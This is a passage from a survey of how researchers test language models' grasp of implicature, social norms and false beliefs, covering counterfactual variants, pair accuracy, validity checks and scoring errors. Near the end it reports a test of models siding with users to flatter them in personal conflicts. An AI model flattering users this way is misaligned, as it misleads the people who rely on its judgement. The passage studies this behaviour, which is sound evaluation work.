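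Some failures probably have nothing to do with norms. A rule to use the word "true" exactly twice had a success rate of 4.6%, but a model could know the rule and still miscount. The rule to write at least three paragraphs had the highest success rate, 65.8%, but chatbots often write three paragraphs anyway. Asking the model to state the rule, and measuring how often it follows each rule in a group that doesn't enforce it, would help to separate learning from counting errors and default habits.

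Invented rules are useful for testing one part of understanding social norms, noticing what a particular group enforces. By design, they don't test the knowledge of existing customs that most norm benchmarks measure and that people rely on every day. The norms in LoSoNA are closer to ordinary social life, but a model's training data may include similar groups.

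## Variants in which the right answer changes

A model can pass every rewrite of the dinner item with the rule "an exam means no", because the right answer stays "no". To detect that rule, researchers need a version with a different right answer. Suppose the reply is still "I have an exam tomorrow" but the question becomes "Are you staying in to study?" The right answer is now "yes". This is a counterfactual variant, a version of an item with a small change that alters the right answer.

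Pair accuracy is the share of original-and-variant pairs in which a model answers both items correctly. Suppose every pair in a test is like this one, with one "no" and one "yes". A rule that uses only the reply gives the same answer both times, so it scores 50% on items and 0% on pairs. Random guessing also scores about 50% on items, but about 25% on pairs. A pair accuracy far below 25% suggests that the model is ignoring the change, which can't be detected from the item score alone.

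Many studies report only separate scores for originals and variants. If a model gets a share a of the originals right and a share b of the variants, its pair accuracy P must lie in this range:

max(0, a + b − 1) ≤ P ≤ min(a, b)

With 80% on each, P could be anywhere from 60% to 80%.

A model could still pass the dinner pair by guessing from the questions and ignoring the reply, because people tend to ask "Are you staying in to study?" when they expect a yes. Adding a second reply prevents this.

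| Question | "I have an exam tomorrow" | "My last exam was this morning" |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you want to have dinner tonight?" | No | Yes |
| "Are you staying in to study?" | Yes | No |

A rule that uses only the question, or only the reply, gets two of the four cells right and never all four.

### Changing the context or a few words

*DRInQ* (Arai and Ren, July 2026) keeps the wording of each question fixed and varies the context. When a stern father asks his daughter, who is gaming, "Have you done your homework?", he means she should stop playing and do it. When a panicked student asks her classmates the same thing, she is implying that she hasn't finished hers. The model receives the question, one context and five possible meanings. The wrong options are meanings the question could have in other contexts, so a model that always gives a question the same meaning will be wrong in most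 contexts.

Arai and Ren selected 30 everyday questions by hand, and GPT-4o expanded them to 300 and wrote the contexts. People then chose the meaning of each item, and the researchers kept the 819 items on which at least four of five people agreed. They tested twelve models on 400 of the harder ones. OpenAI's o3 did best with 67%, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.5 with 65%. GPT-5 and GPT-4o each got 62%, and people averaged 88%. (In their introduction, Arai and Ren give GPT-4o 76%, which does not match their table of results.)

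Item selection widened this gap. The hard items were picked partly because people and models disagreed on them, which lowers the models' scores. If the 88% comes from the people whose agreement decided which items to keep, it could not have been below 80%.

On most implicature tests, the tempting mistake is to take the words literally, but here models also read too much into them. In one item, an older sibling confidently asks a younger one who is struggling with heavy groceries, "Do you need me to carry some of your shopping?" People took this as an offer of help, but one model chose the interpretation "You clearly can't handle that by yourself."

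Some items may also be solvable without the question. For example, when a girl is gaming, "Stop playing and go do your homework" fits no matter what her father asked. Running the test without the questions would show how often this works. The main results also score each context separately, so they don't show how often a model interprets the same question correctly in all its contexts.

*PRAGWORLD* (Vashistha, Bibhuti and colleagues, 2025) did score originals and alterations together. Its 2,614 items are short conversations, each with a yes-or-no question. 500 were made by hand and 2,114 with the help of GPT-4 Turbo and simple algorithms. Most of the seven kinds of alteration change only a word or two. For example, "All grapefruits are in the playroom" becomes "Some grapefruits are in the playroom", which implies that others are elsewhere. A model gets credit for "robust accuracy" only if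 it answers the original and all its alterations correctly. The table gives percentages for the handmade items.

| Model | Originals | Alterations that change the answer | Alterations that keep it | Original and all its alterations | "Yes" items | "No" items |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 71.4 | 71.9 | 69.2 | 42.9 | 52.7 | 93.7 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 78.6 | 74.1 | 74.4 | 49.0 | 66.1 | 86.1 |
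| Llama 3.1 8B | 74.5 | 74.8 | 70.3 | 49.0 | 54.9 | 94.6 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 49.0 | 55.4 | 45.1 | 14.3 | 10.8 | 96.0 |

GPT-3.5's score falls from 71% to 43% because the scoring rule gives credit only when a model answers an original and all its alterations correctly. The percentages are consistent with 98 originals with about four alterations each. If errors were independent, a model with GPT-3.5's accuracy would get only about 17% of these groups entirely right. GPT-3.5 got 43%, so its errors were concentrated in certain conversations. It also did no worse when the right answer changed than when it stayed the same, whereas a model stuck on the original answer would do worse when it changed.

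Only about a third of the alterations change the answer, so a model can sometimes pass a whole group by giving the same answer every time. This is probably how Llama 3.2 1B, which answered "no" to nearly everything, got 14% of the groups right. It would have scored close to zero on strict pairs. Training on the machine-made items raised the robust accuracy of a similar model, Llama 3.2 3B, from 20% to 49%. Its accuracy rose from 17% to 64% on "yes" items and fell from 99% to 87% on "no" items. Much of the gain therefore came from answering "no" less often.

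The models tested in PragWorld are old or small. Many of its questions only ask where some fruit is, so the benchmark tests object tracking at least as much as pragmatics.

### Opposing norms

A variant of a norm item can reverse the norm. In one version, members of a group chat acknowledge a useful link with only an emoji. In another, an emoji alone seems dismissive, and members expect a written reply. A model that always writes a friendly sentence fits into the second group without having learned anything about it.

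*SCENE* (Jacniacki and Bilski, 2026) puts models into live chats with three or four characters played by Gemini 3 Flash. The characters follow a hidden norm and react when the model breaks it, for instance by mocking or correcting the model. Six models each took part in 1,000 chats of up to eight turns, and Gemini 3 Flash also classified what happened.

Average compliance across the models was 0.993 when the group used informal address and 0.643 when it used formal address. Compliance was also higher when the norm called for substantive replies rather than brief reactions (0.971 vs. 0.826) and for elaborate answers rather than concise ones (0.913 vs. 0.817). All six models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, broke the formal norm more often than the informal one, by 27 to 44 percentage points.

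A benchmark with only the informal groups would have made the models look almost perfect. The plain average of the two address figures is 82%, but if they came from matched chats, the formula for pair accuracy would put success on both norms at about 64%. Part of the difference between the address figures may arise because titles are rare in chats. People might also drift into first names, but Jacniacki and Bilski compared only models.

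Other measures do suggest that the strongest models respond to the group. Claude Opus 4.7 backed down after 84.3% of the group's negative reactions and Gemini 3.1 Pro after 79.7%, compared with 57.6 to 71.9% for the four open-weight models. But an apology counts as backing down even if the model later breaks the norm again. Models backed down after 80.4% of direct complaints but only 61.4% of mocking imitations, which take some pragmatic understanding to recognise as criticism.

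Jacniacki and Bilski also checked whether a model that had seen more examples of the norm before first breaking it broke it less often afterwards. The correlation was −0.33 for Claude Opus 4.7 and −0.24 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, and close to zero for the others. A norm that matches how a model already behaves could produce a negative correlation without any learning, since the first breach would come late and further breaches would be rare. But this effect should have produced a negative correlation for the open-weight models too.

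### Cancelling an implicature

Adding "but I'd love to" to the reply about the exam changes the answer to the dinner invitation from "no" to "yes". The cancellation test that Korde and Resnik proposed uses such a phrase to separate an implied refusal from a stated one ("No, I don't want to"), which the phrase would contradict. If c is the cancelling phrase, a model that distinguishes the two should satisfy:

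P(c | implied refusal) > P(c | stated refusal)

Passing this test isn't enough to show that a model inferred the refusal, because a model that missed it would also treat an exam and "I'd love to" as compatible. The word "but" can help distinguish the two cases, since it marks a contrast. After the remark about the exam, a model that inferred the refusal should assign a higher probability to "but I'd love to" than to "and I'd love to". After "I'm starving", which implies a yes, this difference should be smaller or reversed.

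It is unclear whether anyone has run the test since Korde and Resnik proposed it. Researchers can obtain the probabilities from open-weight models, and a version with written answers would work on any model. In that version, researchers would ask the model whether the speaker wants dinner. The right answer is "no" after the plain reply and "yes" after the reply with "but I'd love to". When the same words follow the stated refusal, the model should answer that the speaker has contradicted herself.

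### The altered false-belief stories

The best-known dispute about counterfactual variants concerns stories about false beliefs. In 2023 Michal Kosinski reported that language models could solve such stories about as well as nine-year-olds. In one, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labeled "chocolate" and reads the label. GPT-3.5 assigned a 99% probability to the correct continuation, that she believes the bag is full of chocolate.

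Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, changed a false-belief story so that its character, Sam, no longer had a good reason to hold the false belief. GPT-3.5 barely changed its answer.

| Change to the story | Probability of "chocolate" (%) |
|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | 95 |
| Sam cannot read | 98 |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her it is popcorn | 97 |
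| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | 87 |

In another story, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark then moves the cat to a box. When Ullman asked where Mark thinks the cat is, GPT-3.5 gave the basket a 99% probability, although Mark had moved the cat himself.

Ullman argued that such failures should count for more than a high average. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right and then fails completely on 213 × 261, it probably hasn't learned to multiply, and calling it 99% successful would be misleading. Pair accuracy partly reflects this view, since a model gets no credit for answering the familiar version correctly unless it also answers the variant correctly.

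The altered stories also have weaknesses. In one, Mark phones John to say he is going to move the cat, yet the story still ends by stating that John doesn't know what happened while he was away. Small accidental differences in the prompt affected the answers too. When the prompt asked what Sam loves eating, GPT-3.5 favoured popcorn for the transparent bag, but an extra space in an earlier version had made it favour chocolate.

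The published version of *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?* (Shapira, Levy and colleagues, 2024) expands Ullman's examples into a test of 183 questions about 40 stories. Some stories have correct labels, so a model can't succeed by always expecting a mistaken belief. On the stories about moved objects, GPT-4 scored 97.5% on the originals, but 0% both when the containers were transparent and when the object was on the container instead of inside it. Its pair accuracy would therefore be 0% on pairs made from an original and either of these variants.

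The older text-davinci-002 scored 66.7% and 71.4% on the same two alterations, so the newer model did better on the familiar story but worse on these variants. There were only 73 questions about moved objects in total, so each percentage is based on few answers. Shapira, Levy and colleagues recommended pairing hard questions with easy ones and giving credit only when a model gets both right.

### A failure and a success that both changed meaning

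In *Testing theory of mind in large language models and humans* (2024), the faux pas test was the only one where GPT-4 did worse than people and Llama 2 70B did better. Strachan, Albergo and colleagues used variants of the stories to find out why.

In one story, Jill has just bought curtains, and Lisa tells her that they are horrible. The scored question is whether Lisa knew the curtains were new. GPT-4 recognised that Jill would be hurt, but often answered that the story did not give enough information to tell what Lisa knew. The two GPT models answered that the speaker did know in only two of the 349 responses that the researchers examined.

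They then asked whether it was more likely that Lisa knew or didn't know. GPT-4 now got every story right, so it had been able to make the inference but had not committed to it. A human reader can have the same doubt. One reviewer agreed with GPT-4 about a similar story in which an uncle insults an apple pie, according to the study's published correspondence in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information*. Only 78.4% of people had given the expected answer to that story, so the researchers replaced it in the article with the curtains story, which 92.2% had answered as expected.

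But the right answer was still always "didn't know", so Strachan and colleagues wrote six new stories in three versions each. In one version the speaker's remark suggested that they didn't know the crucial fact, in another it suggested that they did, and in the third it suggested neither. In the curtain story, for example, Lisa might show that she knew by saying that she preferred the old ones. The researchers tested each model 90 times on each version and collected one answer from each of 900 people.

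Compared with the neutral version, GPT-4 correctly chose "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance and "knew" more often when it suggested knowledge. It was unsure in 42 of the 90 neutral cases. Llama 2 70B also chose "didn't know" more often when the remark suggested ignorance, but its answers did not differ reliably between the neutral version and the one that suggested knowledge. It always answered that someone had said something they should not have. GPT-4 reported an offensive remark in only 28% of the stories that suggested knowledge, close to the 30% for humans.

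The variants thus changed the interpretation of both results. GPT-4's low score came largely from caution, and Llama 2 70B's high score came at least partly from a tendency to assume ignorance. The published figures support this, with some qualifications. Llama 2 70B did respond to some differences between the stories, since it distinguished the first two versions. The evidence that it treated the other two alike is weak, as the data were only about 1.8 times as likely under no difference as under a difference. GPT-4 remained unsure in 17 of 90 cases where the remark suggested knowledge, while none of the 298 human answers to those stories were unsure.

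GPT-4's cautious answers should not lose marks in a test of inference. Perhaps they should in a test of how a chatbot behaves, because someone who asks whether a remark was meant to hurt may need to hear which explanation is more likely.

### Whether a failed variant shows a missing ability

Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Ullman qualify the case against the models in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025). They argue that altering a story adds demands beyond reasoning about beliefs. To answer correctly about the transparent bag, a model has to know what transparency means, infer that Sam looks at the contents as well as the label, and combine this with the rest of the story. A model that fails at any of these steps gets the item wrong, even if it can reason about beliefs.

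The wording can also mislead a reader with good pragmatic understanding. Someone watching Sam find a transparent bag would see the popcorn and might ignore the label. But readers of a written story expect each detail to be there for a reason, so "Sam reads the label" suggests that the label matters. Hu, Sosa and Ullman give an example from the test by Shapira, Levy and colleagues in which a hard drive's label is "confusingly" wrong. That word leads readers to expect a confused character, but the right answer is that she isn't confused, because her boss has told her what the drive contains.

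Hu, Sosa and Ullman recommend naming these extra demands, adding control conditions for them, and measuring how well people perform. They accept that the strictest tests make sense for a product whose mistakes could hurt someone, since it then matters little which step failed.

In *Dissecting the Ullman Variations with a SCALPEL*, Pi, Vadaparty and colleagues (2024) used matched controls to look for the step at which models failed. They took 14 stories about transparent containers, added one piece of information at a time and had each model answer every version 20 times. Guessing between the two options would be correct 50% of the time.

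| Information in the story | GPT-4 correct (%) |
|---|---|
| The container is transparent | 20.4 |
| Anyone can see inside it | 20.4 |
| After reading the label, she looks at the container | 40.4 |
| She looks at it and recognises what it says | 27.1 |
| She looks at it and visualises what is inside | 55.7 |
| She looks at it and recognises what is inside | 89.6 |

Explaining "transparent" made no difference, so vocabulary probably wasn't the problem. The sentence with "recognises what it says" is almost the same as the one with "recognises what is inside", so extra length cannot explain the jump to 89.6%. Mentioning the contents and a mental act accounts for part of the gain, but not all of it, as the version with "visualises" shows. Pi and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 had failed to infer that a person who looks at a transparent container recognises what is in it.

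This shows where the model failed but does not fully excuse the failure, because working out what people know from what they can see is part of understanding other minds. With the helpful sentence, the model did not have to do that part. GPT-4 showed that it could use a character's knowledge once the story had supplied it. The older GPT-3.5 reached only 54.3% even with that help.

Variants that shorten a story avoid most of the added demands. In an example from the preprint of *Clever Hans or Neural Theory of Mind?*, Natalie puts a ring in box A and leaves, and Michal moves it to box B. ChatGPT correctly answered that Natalie would look in box A. The variant cuts the sentences in which Natalie leaves and returns, so she is in the room when Michal moves the ring. ChatGPT got this simpler version wrong. The variant requires no new knowledge of physics, though it is a single example and a reader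 might still suspect a trick in such an obvious question.

Strachan and colleagues gave Ullman's alterations of the moved-object story to 757 people, about 50 for each of 15 items. The GPT models did poorly, as before, but people also failed on half of the alterations. According to their reply to reviewers, people had trouble when the character could only learn the truth after coming back into the room. That description fits the transparent containers and the cat sitting on the box, the two alterations on which GPT-4 had scored zero in the earlier test.

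One reviewer was not persuaded, pointing out that the original stories also require physical knowledge, since Sally can't see the marble move from outside the room. The models also did much worse than people, and the article did not examine whether both made the same kinds of mistakes. People get multiplications wrong too, but that does not excuse a machine that fails on nearly every new one. Strachan and colleagues replied that the models might be sticking to a familiar script or failing to apply the physics, and that the alterations can't be used to distinguish these explanations.

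The reviewer's objection would be easier to settle if researchers also calculated pair accuracy for people. A person who gives the standard answer to both the original and the transparent-container variant fails the pair, just as a model does. If many people fail, the variant is a poor standard for models, though a model that never passes would still differ from people.

Even on the standard story, people agree on the answer less than the answer key suggests. In a four-container version described in *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence* (2026), only 59 to 71% of people chose the container where the character had left her violin. When asked to predict their answers, GPT-5 estimated 80 to 85%. It cited research findings in about half of its reasoning traces, but those findings mostly come from simpler two-container stories.

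*Reasoning Promotes Robustness in Theory of Mind Tasks* (de Haan, van der Putten and van Duijn, 2026) used a new story for each of Ullman's principles, because models might have trained on the published stories. Reasoning models, such as GPT-5 and versions of Claude that think before answering, were consistently more robust to the alterations than earlier models. *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning*, from February 2026, still summarized the field as showing that models' success breaks down under small changes. It cites Ullman's study and the one by Shapira, Levy and colleagues, which both tested models that are long out of date.

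De Haan and colleagues attribute the improvement to a more reliable search for the right answer, and doubt that the models reason about minds in a new way. Using new stories also doesn't rule out that developers had trained the models on this type of alteration. Still, the old failures are no longer evidence about current models.

The three-version faux pas test does not seem to have had a similar update. *Applied Theory of Mind and Large Language Models* (2026) is recent, but it used the plain faux pas test and only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-4 scored 92% in both English and German, compared with 95% for adults. GPT-4 did much worse in the study by Strachan and colleagues, probably in part because they scored only the question of what the speaker knew, while the 2026 study gave up to six points per story.

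## Whether repaired tests predict performance elsewhere

Even after a team corrects its answer key, removes giveaway wording and rewords every item, its test may still measure the wrong thing. Suppose all the items are polite refusals from film scripts. A model that has learned how film characters refuse would do well but might miss a real customer's refusal. Finding out requires testing the model on a second task.

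Repairing a test may not change how models rank. If faulty items lower every model's score by about ten points, deleting them raises all the scores but leaves the ranking the same. Heavier rewriting can change the ranking, but perhaps only because the new items require a different mix of abilities.

### How researchers test criterion validity

The usual method is to score many models on both the benchmark and an outside task, then compare the two rankings. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks and n is the number of models, Spearman's rank correlation (without ties) is:

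ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Suppose five models rank 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 on a benchmark and 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 at noticing when customers refuse. The rank correlation is 0.8, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

*The Metacognitive Probe* (2026) reports a rank correlation of 0.643 between its own tasks and MMLU, but the estimate is very imprecise because it is based on only eight models (95% interval from −0.11 to 0.93). *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) used scores from 4,395 models on a public leaderboard to estimate the general capabilities behind benchmark results. Many of these models are probably modified copies of one another, so they provide less independent evidence than 4,395 unrelated models would.

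A strong correlation may also arise because larger models do better at nearly everything. A partial correlation removes the influence of a third variable z, such as size, from the relation between benchmark x and task y:

r(xy·z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

If the benchmark and the task each correlate with size at 0.8 and with each other at 0.64, their partial correlation controlling for size is zero, so size accounts for the whole relation.

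A stricter method is to predict scores for a family of models that played no part in the analysis. Models from one company often share training data, so a pattern may hold only within their family. Researchers fit a formula to all the families but one, predict the scores of the remaining family and repeat this for each family in turn. With y as the real score, ŷ as the prediction and ȳ as the average, the accuracy of the predictions is:

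R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

Perfect predictions give 1. Predicting the average every time gives 0, and anything worse gives a negative number.

### Four benchmarks, their revisions and eight outside tasks

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, applied all these methods to 23 open-weight models from six families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. They used the original and revised versions of four benchmarks: WinoGrande (paraphrased as WinoWhat), HellaSwag (filtered as GoldenSwag), Social IQa (cleaned by Mousavi and colleagues) and PIQA (paraphrased). To control for general capability, they also used one test of grammar, one of mathematics and logic, and one of graduate-level science.

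The table gives the average rank correlation, based on accuracy, between each benchmark's ranking of the models and their rankings on eight outside tasks.

| Benchmark | Original | Revision |
|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.379 | 0.373 |
| WinoGrande | 0.343 | 0.250 |
| HellaSwag | 0.340 | 0.335 |
| Social IQa | 0.279 | 0.282 |

Three of the revisions ranked the models much as the originals had and predicted performance on the outside tasks about as well. WinoWhat ranked the models differently and was a worse predictor. Six of the eight outside tasks concern social or pragmatic understanding, but PIQA, which is about physical objects, was the best predictor on average, and Social IQa was the worst of the four originals. Overall, the benchmarks predicted performance on tasks from their own field no better than on other tasks.

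A model's rank on a benchmark differed from its rank on an outside task by about six places on average. Randomly shuffling 23 models would move each by 7.7 places on average, so the benchmarks were a poor guide to choosing a model for these tasks.

The averages hide large differences between tasks. The next table shows where benchmark scores, combined with model size and the control scores, predicted scores for unseen families better than the average did. Gevers and Daelemans measured success by accuracy and macro-F1, which gives each label equal weight and so penalises a model that always picks the same label.

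| Outside task | What it tests | Items | R² above zero? |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What a character wrongly believes | About 192 | Yes, on both measures |
| TRIP | How actions change objects in a story | About 100 | Yes, on both measures |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | About 201 | Yes, on both measures |
| Implicature | What a sentence implies | About 121 | Macro-F1 only |
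| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is a request | About 64 | Macro-F1 only |
| TimeDial | The timing of events in a dialogue | 60 | Yes, on accuracy, the only measure used |
| SARC7 | Types of sarcasm | About 100 | No |
| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | No |

For accuracy, the best formula reached an R² of 0.48 on False Beliefs and 0.45 on TRIP. The False Beliefs figure was 0.77 higher than with size and the control tests alone, but much of that gain reflects a baseline R² of about −0.28, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Both figures also come from the best of several formulas and are based on only six families.

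When Gevers and Daelemans controlled for model size, model family and the control tests, no correlation between a benchmark and an outside task remained statistically significant. This is weak evidence that the benchmarks measure nothing beyond general capability. With 23 models and at least seven control variables, a correlation would have to be about 0.5 to be significant, even before correcting for testing many pairs. The controls may also remove differences that the benchmarks should detect. For example, if one company's training gave its models a better grasp of social situations, controlling for family would remove that advantage.

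### WinoGrande against its paraphrase

The largest gap in 32 comparisons between an original and its revision was on False Beliefs, where WinoGrande had a rank correlation of 0.883 and WinoWhat 0.351. On the other tasks, WinoWhat's correlations were only about 0.03 lower than WinoGrande's on average.

Sampling error in WinoWhat's scores can hardly explain the gap. It would have to make up about 84% of the variance in the models' WinoWhat scores to reduce 0.883 to 0.351 by itself. In the study by Gevers and colleagues that introduced WinoWhat, it accounts for only about 6% of the variance among the ten main models. The revision therefore probably changed what the test measures. The new wording or the new position of the blank could be responsible.

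Two tests can correlate because they share a flaw, so the higher correlation does not make WinoGrande the better test of understanding. If models can score higher on both tests by recognising familiar sentence patterns, a revision that removes this advantage from one will lower the correlation but improve that test. To tell whether the revision is better, someone would have to compare both versions with a task that doesn't have the flaw.

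The outside tasks have weaknesses too. CEI has only 31 items, so the score of a model that gets half of them right has a standard error of nine points, and even a perfect benchmark could not predict the scores well. In TimeDial, the correct answer is always in the same position. On Implicature, several correlations were significantly negative when performance was measured by macro-F1, meaning that models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse. A problem with the task or its scoring is at least as likely an explanation as more capable models being worse at these implicatures.

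All eight tasks also share the benchmarks' format, in which the model's answer is the option with the highest probability. A shared format can raise correlations, and Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP may be easier to predict partly because they resemble ordinary benchmarks. None of the tasks requires the model to reply to anyone. The comparison is less like a trial in a customer-service chat than a check of what *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks* (2026) calls concurrent validity, the agreement between independently built tests of the same ability.

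The models date from 2022 to 2024, and nine had no training in following instructions. The results might differ for the leading models of 2026, many of which score near the maximum on the older benchmarks.

### Mental states and pragmatics

In *On Emergent Social World Models*, Tsvilodub, Klumpp and colleagues (2026) tested 48 open models on 22 datasets about mental states and 16 about pragmatics. The models' average scores in the two areas correlated at 0.68, and mental-state scores predicted pragmatics scores better than scores on two general language tests did. This relation looks stronger than most of those in the benchmark study, possibly because averaging over many datasets cancels some of the noise that affects a single small task. But the controls did not include general reasoning, which could raise both scores.

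Tsvilodub and colleagues then looked for a shared mechanism inside 20 of the models. They compared the models' internal activity on stories about mental states with their activity on similar stories that did not require thinking about minds. In one pair, the first story is about Tom's keys, which move while he is out running, and the second is about a printed bus schedule that goes out of date. They switched off the units that responded most differently to the two kinds of story, at most 1% of the total, and retested the models.

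Switching off the mental-state units lowered accuracy on both mental-state and pragmatics tasks, but switching off the same number of the least responsive units caused most of the same drop. For a model that started at 60% on pragmatics, the estimates imply a fall of about seven points, of which fewer than two came from choosing the mental-state units rather than the least responsive ones.

The units did not turn out to be specific to social reasoning either. Tsvilodub and colleagues predicted that removing them would harm pragmatics more than general language ability, but the evidence for this was inconclusive. Removing them also harmed entity tracking, the ability to follow where things are and what happens to them. A model may therefore do well on both false-belief and implicature tests partly because it keeps track of a story's details.

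### Predicting a partner and adapting to one

A model can predict what someone will do and still fail to act on the prediction. Riemer, Ashktorab and colleagues (2025) demonstrated this in *Position* with 100 rounds of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent that always made the same move. A win added one point and a loss subtracted one. The table compares how often each player correctly predicted the opponent's move with how many points per round it fell short of perfect play. Random play would fall short by 1.0 on average.

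| Player | Correct predictions (%) | Points lost per round |
|---|---|---|
| Simple learning program | 97.4 | 0.083 |
| Llama 2 70B | 96.8 | 0.971 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 96.7 | 0.542 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled 32B | 63.7 | 0.074 |

Llama 2 70B almost always correctly predicted what would come next but played little better than at random. If it had acted on its own predictions, it would have lost only 0.048 points per round. The small reasoning model derived from DeepSeek-R1 played nearly perfectly but predicted poorly, so a test of prediction alone would have ranked it below Llama 2 70B, the weaker player.

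Some of the failures may have little to do with understanding others. When Riemer and colleagues told Llama 3 70B the opponent's next move, it still lost 0.238 points per round. It no longer had to predict the move, so it must have had trouble using the information. All of these models are also old.

*EnactToM* (Juneja, Lu and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar gap in newer models. Agents in a simulated household see different things and can exchange only a few messages. For example, one agent may have to open a fridge and make sure that a teammate in another room knows it has been opened. Seven models, including GPT-5.4, attempted these tasks and answered questions about what the other agents knew. On the hard tasks, they averaged 45.0% on the questions, but no model completed any task in all three attempts.

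That comparison exaggerates the gap, because it compares an average with a score that requires three successes. The models completed 5.2% of single attempts on the hard tasks, still far below 45.0%. But the builders had generated the hard tasks mostly from examples that leading models had failed. On the standard tasks, which drew somewhat less heavily on failures, Gemini Pro completed 39.2% of its attempts and got 27.5% on the questions, while GPT-5.4 got 17.5% on both. The percentages are consistent with there being only 40 tasks of each kind. How much the models' answers overstate their behaviour depends on how the builders choose the tasks.

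Interactive tasks may still be a useful outside criterion. Momentè, Suglia and colleagues (2025) found in *Triangulating LLM Progress through Benchmarks, Games, and Cognitive Tests* that games such as Taboo distinguished between models better than standard question-answering benchmarks did. Social and emotional skills also correlated more with performance on the games than on the benchmarks.

### Advice in ordinary conversation

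For norms, a natural criterion is the advice a model gives without a list of answers to choose from. *Naturalistic measure of social norms alignment* uses 3,023 dilemmas that listeners sent to a Danish radio programme. In one, a woman's partner keeps seeing his former girlfriend and mentions it only when asked. Each model receives the dilemma as an ordinary message. Other models then split its advice into separate suggestions and match these with what the programme's panel, usually three guests, advised for or against.

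A small model, Mistral Small 3.2, scored highest at 0.568. Gemma 3 27B, GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Flash scored between 0.516 and 0.522. The scoring formula may explain part of this order. Half of the score is the number of agreeing suggestions divided by the total number that the model and the panel made. If the panel makes eight suggestions and a model matches four of them, that half is 0.29 when the model makes six suggestions and 0.17 when it makes sixteen. Extra suggestions that don't match the panel's therefore lower the score, even if they are sensible.

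The researchers checked the individual steps against human annotations, but did not test whether people would consider the higher-scoring advice closer to Danish norms. The panel's guests were also speaking in public on an entertainment programme. The measure is a promising outside task for checking multiple-choice norm tests, but it needs to be validated first.

A benchmark score may not predict how a model performs in the product people use, even when the questions are identical. Researchers usually test models through a programming interface (API), which lets software send prompts directly, while most users type into a chatbot. In *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026) sent the same prompts both ways to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Across nine benchmarks, scores averaged 3.4 points lower through the chatbots.

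Some gaps were much larger. GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 19.0 points lower on WinoGrande through the chatbot than through the programming interface. Another test paired posts about personal conflicts with versions that reversed who was at fault, and a model failed a pair if it sided with the writer both times. Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 28.4 points lower on this test through the chatbot, so it looked much less inclined to flatter users when tested through the programming interface.

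The two routes' rankings of the seven systems correlated at only 0.52 on average. This is partly because small chance differences can reorder systems with close scores. The correlation was 0.11 on MMLU, where all the systems scored about 92 to 96%, but 0.96 on a knowledge test where scores ranged from 12 to 63%.

Wang and colleagues added publicly circulated copies of the chatbots' hidden instructions to their prompts. For the five systems they could test, the average gap, regardless of direction, fell only from 6.5 to 6.4 points. They could not confirm that each chatbot ran exactly the same model as the programming interface, so differences between models may explain part of the gap. The lower score matters to someone choosing a chatbot, whatever its cause.

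### When the validity check is faulty

Checks of a benchmark can contain mistakes of their own, and a mistake can look like a reassuring result. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *Auditing the Audit*, recorded the errors they made while testing two small models on five safety benchmarks. They edited the items and checked whether the scores changed only when they should. The errors fell into five groups:

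- Edits that never reached the model. One edit was meant to restyle the labels of the answer options, but the scoring program built its own prompts and ignored it. On two benchmarks, every "edited" prompt was identical to the original, so the scores could only look stable.
- Unreadable answers. A script recognised only 44% of one model's replies and marked the rest wrong, so a change in wording could alter the score without altering the model's judgement.
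- Scoring that did not fit the benchmark. One model scored 99% on a test of stereotypes, apparently a sign of fairness, because the program had counted the stereotyped sentence as correct.
- Broken pairs in the statistics. The program resampled the original and edited items separately when it calculated the margin of error, although each edited item belonged with its original.
- Misread results. On a test of social bias, a fair model should give the same answer when the people's demographic details change, while on a test of common misconceptions, some edits should reverse the answer. A single measure of sensitivity therefore means different things on the two tests.

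The last error is easy to make in pragmatics because the correct answer stays the same in a held-out rewrite but changes in a counterfactual variant.

Li and colleagues introduced one of the scoring errors while repairing an earlier fault. Their new program looked for two answer words among the 50 most likely next words. On most items neither word was there, so the program returned the same default answer each time, and rewording the items appeared to have no effect. They discovered the error only when they inspected the probabilities behind the scores.

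The study tested two models and included no benchmark of norms or pragmatics, so it cannot show how common such errors are. Li and colleagues recommend that benchmark auditors publish a log listing each error they find, the scores before and after correcting it, and a test that would catch it if it returned.
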